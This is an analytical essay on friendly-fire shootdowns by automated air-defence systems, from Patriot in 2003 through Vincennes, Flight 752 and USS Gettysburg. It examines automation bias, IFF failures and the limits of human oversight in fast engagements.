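Nobody could have diagnosed a rounding error while the Scud was falling, but a restart during almost any quiet minute and a half in the preceding four days would have removed it. A crew might reasonably have worried that a Scud would arrive during the restart, but the six batteries protecting Dhahran could perhaps have taken turns. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) rejects the label "normal accident" for Dhahran because engineers understood the cause and had already written the fix.

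### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

When a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003, it had about 60 Patriot batteries in the region to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending over 30 days. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period.

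Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But the batteries engaged only nine real missiles, so the two aircraft made up 18 percent of their 11 engagements. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls that rate unacceptable. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare identification errors can make up a large share of engagements.

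### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through nearly 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. It was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

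The Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. But the criteria they relied on to identify an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types in use around the world, and a jet coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

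An IFF reply would still have prevented the launch, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The Tornado's crew did not know it had failed, so they could not follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF. The Patriot battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. This may overstate their importance, since a transponder without power would presumably have answered neither type of query.

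The battery was also poorly connected because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a view of the wider airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet whose transponder was not responding.

The RAF inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. On the British figure, the crew had three times the 20 seconds that the officer in the invented case took. Waiting would have helped them, since the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and this crew had no particular reason to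 think that waiting would help.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence. It attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Its account is more useful for preventing another shooting, because transponders will sometimes fail. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings recommended that every aircraft carry out an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, which would reveal a fault long before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

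### The F-16

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar but caused no casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

Unlike on the training manual's cruiser, a lock-on was poor evidence here of an imminent attack, because friendly radars were also locking on to friendly aircraft. The pilot could not use IFF to identify the radar, since it lets a battery query an aircraft but not the reverse. It is unclear whether the F-16's transponder had failed to answer the Patriot. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, said the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi. He also expected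 investigators to look at Patriot's automated engagement mode, in which the radar can lock on without an operator.

The control station may have been empty. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, but it gives no source. Riggs, who was with the battery, recalls in an account in the AI Incident Database that everyone mistook the American missile's explosion for a mortar attack. That mistake may have led to the story that the control station was empty.

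Central Command did not say how many seconds the pilot had. Other aircrews had handled a Patriot lock-on by dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling the airborne radar controllers to have the battery break its lock, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. Only the call could have corrected the mistake, but several people would have had to respond before the pilot felt forced to shoot.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

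After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby, though the computers could remain in automatic mode. This gave people more time, but it also meant that a routine order to ready the launchers could cause the system to fire.

| Mode | Launcher on standby | Launcher ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches if an operator authorises it |
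| Automatic | No launch | Launches at any track that meets the criteria, unless an operator stops it |

In automatic mode, moving a launcher to ready causes it to fire if a hostile track is already on the screen, whereas in semi-automatic mode the same action only prepares the launcher to fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was near Karbala, flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. Each report made the other crews more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which describes a summary released by Central Command.

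The tactical director at the command post then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two missiles launched. Riggs reports that a tab on the operators' display would have shown whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but nobody had time to check it. The crew celebrated when they saw their target disappear, but the missiles had killed White.

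Hawley's evidence for this sequence is good but incomplete. Hawley's team studied the inquiry documents for the Army in 2004. Earlier that year Riggs, citing unnamed sources, had also described an order to make the launchers ready, followed by an automated launch. According to the Central Command summary, the command post instead ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts agree if investigators treated the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire, which it was in automatic mode. But the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can check the exact timing, and only Hawley reports what the director intended. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures but does not specify which ones.

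An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command's summary says the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley says the missile track was entirely false and caused by electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. In that case, the interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, would have flown to where the missile was supposed to be, searched for a target and found White's aircraft. None of these accounts attributes the shootdown to White's transponder, and if the track was false, a working transponder might not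 have saved the aircraft, because the computer was not firing at the aircraft's own track.

If interference caused the track, the second battery's report added little evidence, because two radars that interfere with each other can both show the same false track. The links between units worked well enough in this case to spread a mistake, whereas the Tornado crew had lacked a good link to other units.

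A second F/A-18 was flying with White, and its track also changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Riggs's sources say that a battery about 100 miles further south received orders to launch at it. That crew had more time before the predicted impact, so its officers checked the flight data and held their fire. This is the best evidence from that night that extra seconds could save an aircraft, though it comes from unnamed soldiers.

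### Boredom, panic and misplaced trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews at work.

People are bad at watching for something rare. After hours without incident, they notice a problem late and then need more time to understand it. Hawley calls it unrealistic to expect the supervisor of an automated system to stay highly vigilant for long periods. Telling crews to pay more attention would therefore do little good.

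In both shootings, the operators were looking at the track that mattered, so inattention does not explain them very well. The operators believed the computer's information about the track. In his reports, Hawley calls this automation bias, which can affect even alert operators. It is an unwarranted reliance on an automated system that leads people to check less and to accept its recommendations.

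The Army had encouraged that trust. After the 1991 war, its units believed that Patriot had performed superbly, and automatic mode became normal. Operational tests had shown that the computer could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem and training courses did not cover it. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait track what looked like a ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks, but according to an Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

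Training made it harder for crews to question what the screen showed. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills", which taught soldiers to carry out a procedure quickly but gave them little practice at judging unusual cases. The Army had also cut training and reduced the experience of its crews after 1991, although supervising an automated system takes more understanding than operating a simpler one. According to Hawley, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. Such a crew is nominally on the loop but cannot recognise when to intervene.

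Hawley had described the same dangers in a working paper in 1992, so the warning signs were not found only in hindsight. A warrant officer on the later investigation said the paper had "predicted everything that happened". When the Army tested upgraded software a few years after the invasion, with crews whose training had again gone badly, mistaken shootings like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. These tests add to the evidence from 2003, since two shootings alone are a small basis for a theory.

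Hawley wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when they can trust the computer and when they should check its answer. By 2017, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching trainees to question a track's classification. But it had not made the courses much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient.

### More control, and the missiles Patriot did stop

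The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give crews evidence of an aircraft's identity even if its transponder was silent.

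Human approval can also come too late. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific permission for every shot. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

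The Army defends the system by citing the missiles it stopped. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriot destroyed all nine missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one, but agreed that none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The first was heading towards an area that held 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A soldier in the control station told Riggs about wondering at first whether it was real, and taking much longer to decide could have been disastrous.

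In 2003, Patriot hit nine Iraqi missiles and left another six alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The nine were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, though their short range gave crews less time. How many Scuds Patriot stopped in 1991 is much less certain. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute about it.

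On 23 June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. American and Qatari Patriots defeated the attack without casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). A Qatari general cited by Janes said that defenders shot down all seven missiles in the first group and 11 of the 12 that followed. The remaining missile landed inside the base and caused no losses. Describing the American crews, General Caine asked listeners to imagine being the tactical director, a lieutenant aged 25 or 26, according to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched*.

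Hawley accepts that defending against a large salvo requires a high degree of automation. The attack on Al Udeid was close to the kind for which automatic mode makes sense. Many missiles arrived together, and commanders had largely evacuated the base beforehand. There were therefore probably few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake, whereas nearly every aircraft over Karbala in 2003 was friendly.

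A crew may also have to choose how far to trust the computer without knowing which kind of attack it faces. Riggs's sources say that on the day after White's death, the battery that had fired saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the battalion command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but the battery would have let a real missile through if there had been one among them.

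## Two airliners shot down: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176. In both cases a person decided to fire, so the two shootdowns are a test of whether a human in the loop adds slack to an engagement.

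### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The ship was already in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The air force had just moved some F-14 fighters there. Captain Will Rogers was directing the ship from its combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles.

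Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

| Ship's time | Recorded distance and height of the airliner | On Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft | Radar detects the aircraft; it becomes track 4474 |
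| 9:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The computer changes the track number to 4131 |
| 9:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; headquarters agrees but wants a warning first |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
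| 9:54:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 9:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | The first of two missiles launches |
| 9:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which sent loose gear flying around the room. One weapon system operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times before a colleague completed the steps needed to make it available.

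The time available depended on the type of aircraft. An F-14 might have carried Maverick missiles, with a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship's own missiles were less effective inside 10 miles. At 380 knots, the airliner took about 95 seconds to fly from 20 miles away to 10.

The aircraft's failure to answer the radio also counted against it, although, like silence after an IFF query, this was weak evidence of an enemy. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor. Others went out on the civilian distress frequency, but the inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to it. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

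### Two pieces of data from other aircraft

Throughout the flight, the airliner's transponder replied to IFF queries in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, and the console then accepted replies from around that distance. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but for almost 90 seconds the console still accepted replies from the area around the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II reply, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried it to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor added that label to the large screen in front of the captain. The ship's main computer never recorded a Mode II reply from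 the airliner.

The second mix-up may have involved the track number. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a radio data link, and each ship had its own block of numbers. Vincennes called the airliner 4474, but the US frigate Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer on Vincennes correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474 without alerting the operators. About three minutes later, the British destroyer Manchester sent out a track numbered 4474 for a US Navy jet more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

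Rogers later said he had asked what 4474 was doing, meaning the aircraft approaching his ship. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, says he was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

Cox presents the mix-up as fact, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The tapes show that one console called up track 4474 for five seconds at 9:52, when the jet was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, yet the identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445, and the ship's report that day gave the same figure. This is good evidence that somebody attached the jet's data to the airliner. But the ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so nobody can confirm that Rogers asked the question or what answer he received.

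The inquiry concluded that there was no track mix-up on the data link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which concerns 4474, a number that two aircraft held one after the other. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) notes that the inquiry team reportedly received a briefing on the reused number but never fully included it in their report. *The vincennes incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) treats the mix-up as one possible explanation.

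### A climbing aircraft that the crew thought was diving

Iran Air 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. But several people on Vincennes reported or later remembered a descent, which made it look like an F-14 beginning an attack.

Fogarty's team consulted Navy medical experts and suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack unconsciously made the data fit one. The tactical information coordinator, the sailor who made most of the reports, was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and was shouting by the end. The inquiry also suggested a simpler mistake, that the coordinator may have misread the distance as the altitude, or may have read out only distances, which were falling, and others took them for altitudes.

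Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea, so some crew members may have remembered a real descent but placed it too early.

Rogers rejected the idea that stress had distorted the crew's perception. His book reproduces a medical report, quoted by Roberts, that called it "highly implausible" that five or more people would all misread their displays in the same way. But one person could have called up the wrong track or misread a number, and the others could have believed what they heard.

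Rogers's main adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but relayed the reports of a descent without checking them. The large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crowe also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

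### The official verdict and the missing half-hour

The inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available and that no American sailor had been negligent. It said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon did not plan to discipline anyone, but it did plan to modify the ships' displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

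The main criticism of the inquiry is that it examined the last few minutes closely without asking why Rogers had so little time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* points out that Vincennes had spent half an hour racing towards the Iranian boats. Rogers said he was going there to protect his helicopter after a boat had fired at it. But the pilot admitted under oath that he had flown closer to the boats than the rules allowed, and the helicopter could have left at three times the ship's speed.

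In the official account, two boats turned towards the American ships, Rogers took this as hostile intent, and headquarters then gave permission to fire. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Vincennes entered Iranian waters at about 9:40, received permission at 9:41 and opened fire at about 9:43. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats had turned at 9:42, a minute after the permission. If these times are right, the boats' turn cannot have been the reason for the permission.

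This criticism seems right to me about the time pressure, because a slower approach would have left Rogers's crew freer to examine the aircraft. It does not show that anybody knew the aircraft was an airliner.

The commander of Sides, David Carlson, saw nearly the same data but was not in a gun battle. He noted that the aircraft was climbing, fairly slow and emitting no radar signals, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship in this way, and he told his crew that it was not a threat. Cox says Carlson recognised it as an airliner, but by Carlson's own account he still thought it might be an F-14, and his crew identified the civilian transponder code only as Vincennes fired. Carlson did not challenge Rogers because he assumed that an Aegis cruiser had information he did not.

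An officer on Vincennes had also called out that the aircraft might be commercial, about three minutes before Rogers fired. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the crew kept treating the aircraft as an F-14.

### A launcher that had lost its bearings

Hours before Flight 752 took off, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air defence units were expecting retaliation. Civilian flights were still leaving Tehran. Iran's military air defence coordinators had cleared Flight 752 to depart, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020).

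One of the missile units near Tehran had recently moved. After a move, the crew must realign the system so that directions on its display match directions on the ground. Iran's investigators said the crew had failed to do this properly. They put the error at 107 degrees in July 2020 and at 105 degrees in their final report in March 2021.

With an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft to the south-east, at a bearing of 145 degrees, would appear at 250 degrees, in the west-south-west. The airliner had left an airport south-east of the unit, but on the display it seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq.

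The operator tried to report the target to command, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without authorisation, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said a few days after the attack that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

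The unit fired two missiles. Iran's investigators attributed the crash to the first. The second exploded 12 seconds after the first and probably did not affect the aircraft, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. Stopping after one shot, the main protection a human in the loop offers in Scharre's scheme, would therefore not have saved anybody aboard.

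A Canadian government team thought Iran's explanation was inadequate. Its report, Global Affairs Canada's *The downing of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752* (2021), draws on classified material and advice from missile experts. The team accepted that an operator could misalign the system by 105 degrees, but said this should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb. The Canadian *Factual Analysis* adds that a working launcher of this type should let its operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile.

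The misalignment would also have shifted every other target on the display, so comparing a single track with another radar's could have exposed it. Iran's military had civilian radar data and flight information for Flight 752 at a coordination centre. According to the Canadian report's chapter *Command and Control Failures*, Iran has not shown whether anyone passed this information to the missile unit.

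Canada is not neutral, because 55 of its citizens died. Its investigators also could not examine the site or question the operator. They found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, according to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*. But their technical objection is strong, because the misalignment explains why the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction, but not why the operator mistook a climbing airliner for a missile.

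### Would more automation have helped?

The two cases involve three different faults, and automation would have affected each one differently.

The Iranian crew did not realign the launcher. A device that measured the launcher's heading after every move, and blocked firing until the crew had corrected any error, could have prevented this mistake without using any of the ten seconds available during the engagement. But if the device failed, it could also disable the launcher during a real attack. Automating the decision to fire would have been riskier, because a computer using the wrong heading would also have placed the airliner in the wrong part of the sky. It might still have done better than the operator if its criteria had relied on speed and climb. An automatic alignment check with a loud warning, which a commander could override, seems the best compromise.

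On Vincennes, the crew attached information to the wrong aircraft, while the Aegis system's data were more accurate. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on those data. It recommended finding a way to make the IFF console follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would have prevented the false Mode II reading. But the computer had also changed the track number without alerting anyone, and in 2003 Patriot's computers misclassified friendly aircraft.

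Letting Aegis decide when to fire could have been worse still. The system could not identify aircraft types, and the Navy's local instructions told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A computer that followed those instructions and fired at any such aircraft within 20 miles would have destroyed Flight 655 at least a minute before Rogers did. It makes more sense to automate the matching of data to tracks, and to alert operators whenever a number changes, than to automate the identification of aircraft.

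The third fault was that approval could not arrive in time. A working data link could have sent the flight's details to the Iranian launcher before the operator saw the aircraft, so that nobody needed to ask. Software could also have blocked any launch that command had not approved. That would have saved Flight 752, but it would also have prevented a crew that had lost contact with command from firing at a cruise missile, which covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds when flying at 250 metres a second. Removing the need for approval would have let that crew fire, but it would also have permitted the launch at Flight 752.

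Vincennes did receive approval in time, but having to seek it did not prevent the shootdown. Headquarters agreed to the engagement within about a minute, with no live data link to check the ship's claim that the aircraft was an F-14. This supports the argument that human approval adds little slack under time pressure. The person approving has only seconds, often depends on the same mistaken report as the person asking, and may fear that refusing will lead to the loss of the ship.

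Rogers's conduct is partly evidence against that argument. By holding fire at 20 miles, he gave his crew more than a minute to discover the mistake, but they kept repeating it. Carlson, who had reached a better judgement 18 miles away, said nothing over the radio.

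## USS Gettysburg and the aircraft of its own strike group

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighter jets over the Red Sea. The jets were F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg belonged to the carrier's own strike group, the warships and aircraft that operate with a carrier and protect it. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another jet.

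Gettysburg has the same Aegis combat system as Vincennes, and both captains decided to fire. On Vincennes, Aegis had recorded the Iranian airliner's altitude and transponder replies correctly, but the crew got them wrong. On Gettysburg, faulty equipment kept the jets' identities off the screens, and the crew trusted what the screens still showed.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. Marine Corps Times gives the fullest account of the 152-page report, which the Navy released with heavy redactions on 4 December 2025.

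### From the evening strikes to the first launch

Times here are in Zulu time, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time. It is three hours behind Yemen time, so some accounts date the shootdown to 21 December.

The confusion began during planning, when the carrier's air wing prepared an air defence briefing for the night. The group's air and missile defence commander never fully approved the briefing, and it did not reach every unit involved. Gettysburg was responsible for running the group's air defence, but its crew took no part in planning the strikes, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Members of the watch team in the ship's combat information centre did not understand the timing, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

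The strikes on Houthi targets began at around 5 p.m. An hour later the ship lost Link 16, the radio data link that ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and identities. The link came back just after 9 p.m.

The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators he was "surprised" by the change and had called his superiors to voice concern. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes a US official who said the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. The threat was therefore real, and a slow response to a missile could have cost many lives.

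As the defending aircraft flew back to the carrier, a new watch team was taking over in Gettysburg's combat information centre. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because the ship's helicopter was landing. The ship's IFF system and the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the strike group's surveillance aircraft, both malfunctioned. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new team did not know about the IFF fault.

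Observers on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The late change of tasks may have caused this error, since anyone counting aircraft against the original plan could have stopped too early, but the published accounts do not establish that. Two of the jets still in the air then appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

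The three-hour Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours earlier, so it cannot explain the missing labels by itself. But the link had been unreliable for weeks, and investigators also found a problem with the messages aircraft send to report their position and identity. They described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

That belief changed what a missing label meant to the crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten friendly aircraft and one missile approach a ship. If the equipment labels 99 percent of friendly aircraft, an average of 0.1 friendly aircraft will lack a label, so an unlabelled track is the missile about 91 percent of the time. If a fault means that the equipment labels only 70 percent, an average of three friendly aircraft will lack a label, and the chance that an unlabelled track is the missile falls to about 25 percent. A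 crew that doesn't know about the fault will still assume 91 percent. If it also believes that every friendly aircraft has landed, it has no reason to consider that the track might be friendly.

### How a jet could lose its identity

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources. The report later confirmed faults in IFF and the data link, but some of his other details appear only in his account.

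By his account, at least one operator on Gettysburg received a valid reply from the jet in Mode 5, an encrypted IFF mode that only friendly forces can answer. The ship then prepared to land its helicopter. A cruiser's crew shuts down much of the radar during a landing to avoid harming the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator identified the jet as an incoming missile.

If this is right, the order of the steps decided the outcome. A crew that loses a track can lose the identity attached to it. Landing the helicopter after the jets were back on the carrier would have done no harm, and landing it earlier would have left more time to query the jets again with the radar at full coverage. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* confirms that the reduced coverage lasted until shortly before the launches.

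Eyer also describes a last-moment safeguard that should have worked. The ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before it launches a missile, and the system will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. But the software sometimes delayed Mode 5 messages, and the safeguard cannot block a shot if the reply never reaches it. Similarly, a Patriot crew had been free to fire on the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder was silent.

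Designers could reverse the rule and block every shot unless the system has positively identified the target as an enemy. That would have protected the jets, but the ship might have been unable to defend itself, because a cruise missile does not answer IFF queries either. A better compromise would be to have the system warn the crew when its own IFF equipment is unreliable, so that the captain at least knows the automatic check has little value.

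Two other chances to identify the jet failed, according to Eyer. One operator recognised it from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. The Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships combine their radar data, was also down. Eyer thinks a working network would have ruled out the mistake. He may be overstating this, because investigators found that IFF data on Gettysburg sometimes did not match the network's tracks.

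The captain decided to fire, and the automation affected that decision through what it displayed and what it left out. None of the accounts reports that Aegis launched the missiles by itself.

### The second missile and the missing order

The first jet was a tanker, a Super Hornet carrying fuel for other aircraft. Its crew saw the missile leave Gettysburg and thought it was going after a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. "Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked. The weapon systems officer was already watching it, and both of them ejected.

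A second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the tanker, was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then a second missile. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the crew considered ejecting but did not. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. They landed safely on the carrier.

On the carrier, a battle watch captain was following the engagement for the admiral commanding the strike group. Eyer explains that the group works by "command by negation", meaning subordinate commanders can act on their own authority unless a superior overrules them. In this report's terms, Gettysburg's captain was in the loop and the admiral's staff were on the loop, so the cruiser could keep firing unless the staff intervened.

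At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the display's symbol for friendly forces, on what the group had earlier identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The investigators found that, for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop. Both launches took place at 11:25 or 11:26.

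The time available for such an order depends on the missiles' flight times. The published accounts do not give these, but the Vincennes shootdown allows a rough estimate. The Vincennes fired an earlier version of the same missile, which took 21 seconds to reach an airliner about eight miles away. *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024), published in The Maritime Executive, cites a source who put the tanker about 10 miles from the carrier. If the Gettysburg was at a similar distance from the jets, each missile would have needed around 25 seconds. The table assumes this flight time and launches exactly 60 seconds apart.

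| Seconds after the first launch | Event | What an order at this point could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The crew treats the jets as missiles | Prevent both launches |
| 0 | First launch | Save the first jet, but only by stopping a missile in flight |
| 25 | The missile reaches the first jet | Prevent the second launch |
| 60 | Second launch | Save the second jet, but only by stopping a missile in flight |
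| 85 | The missile passes the second jet | Prevent any further launches |
| Almost 300 | End of the period without an order | Prevent any further launches |

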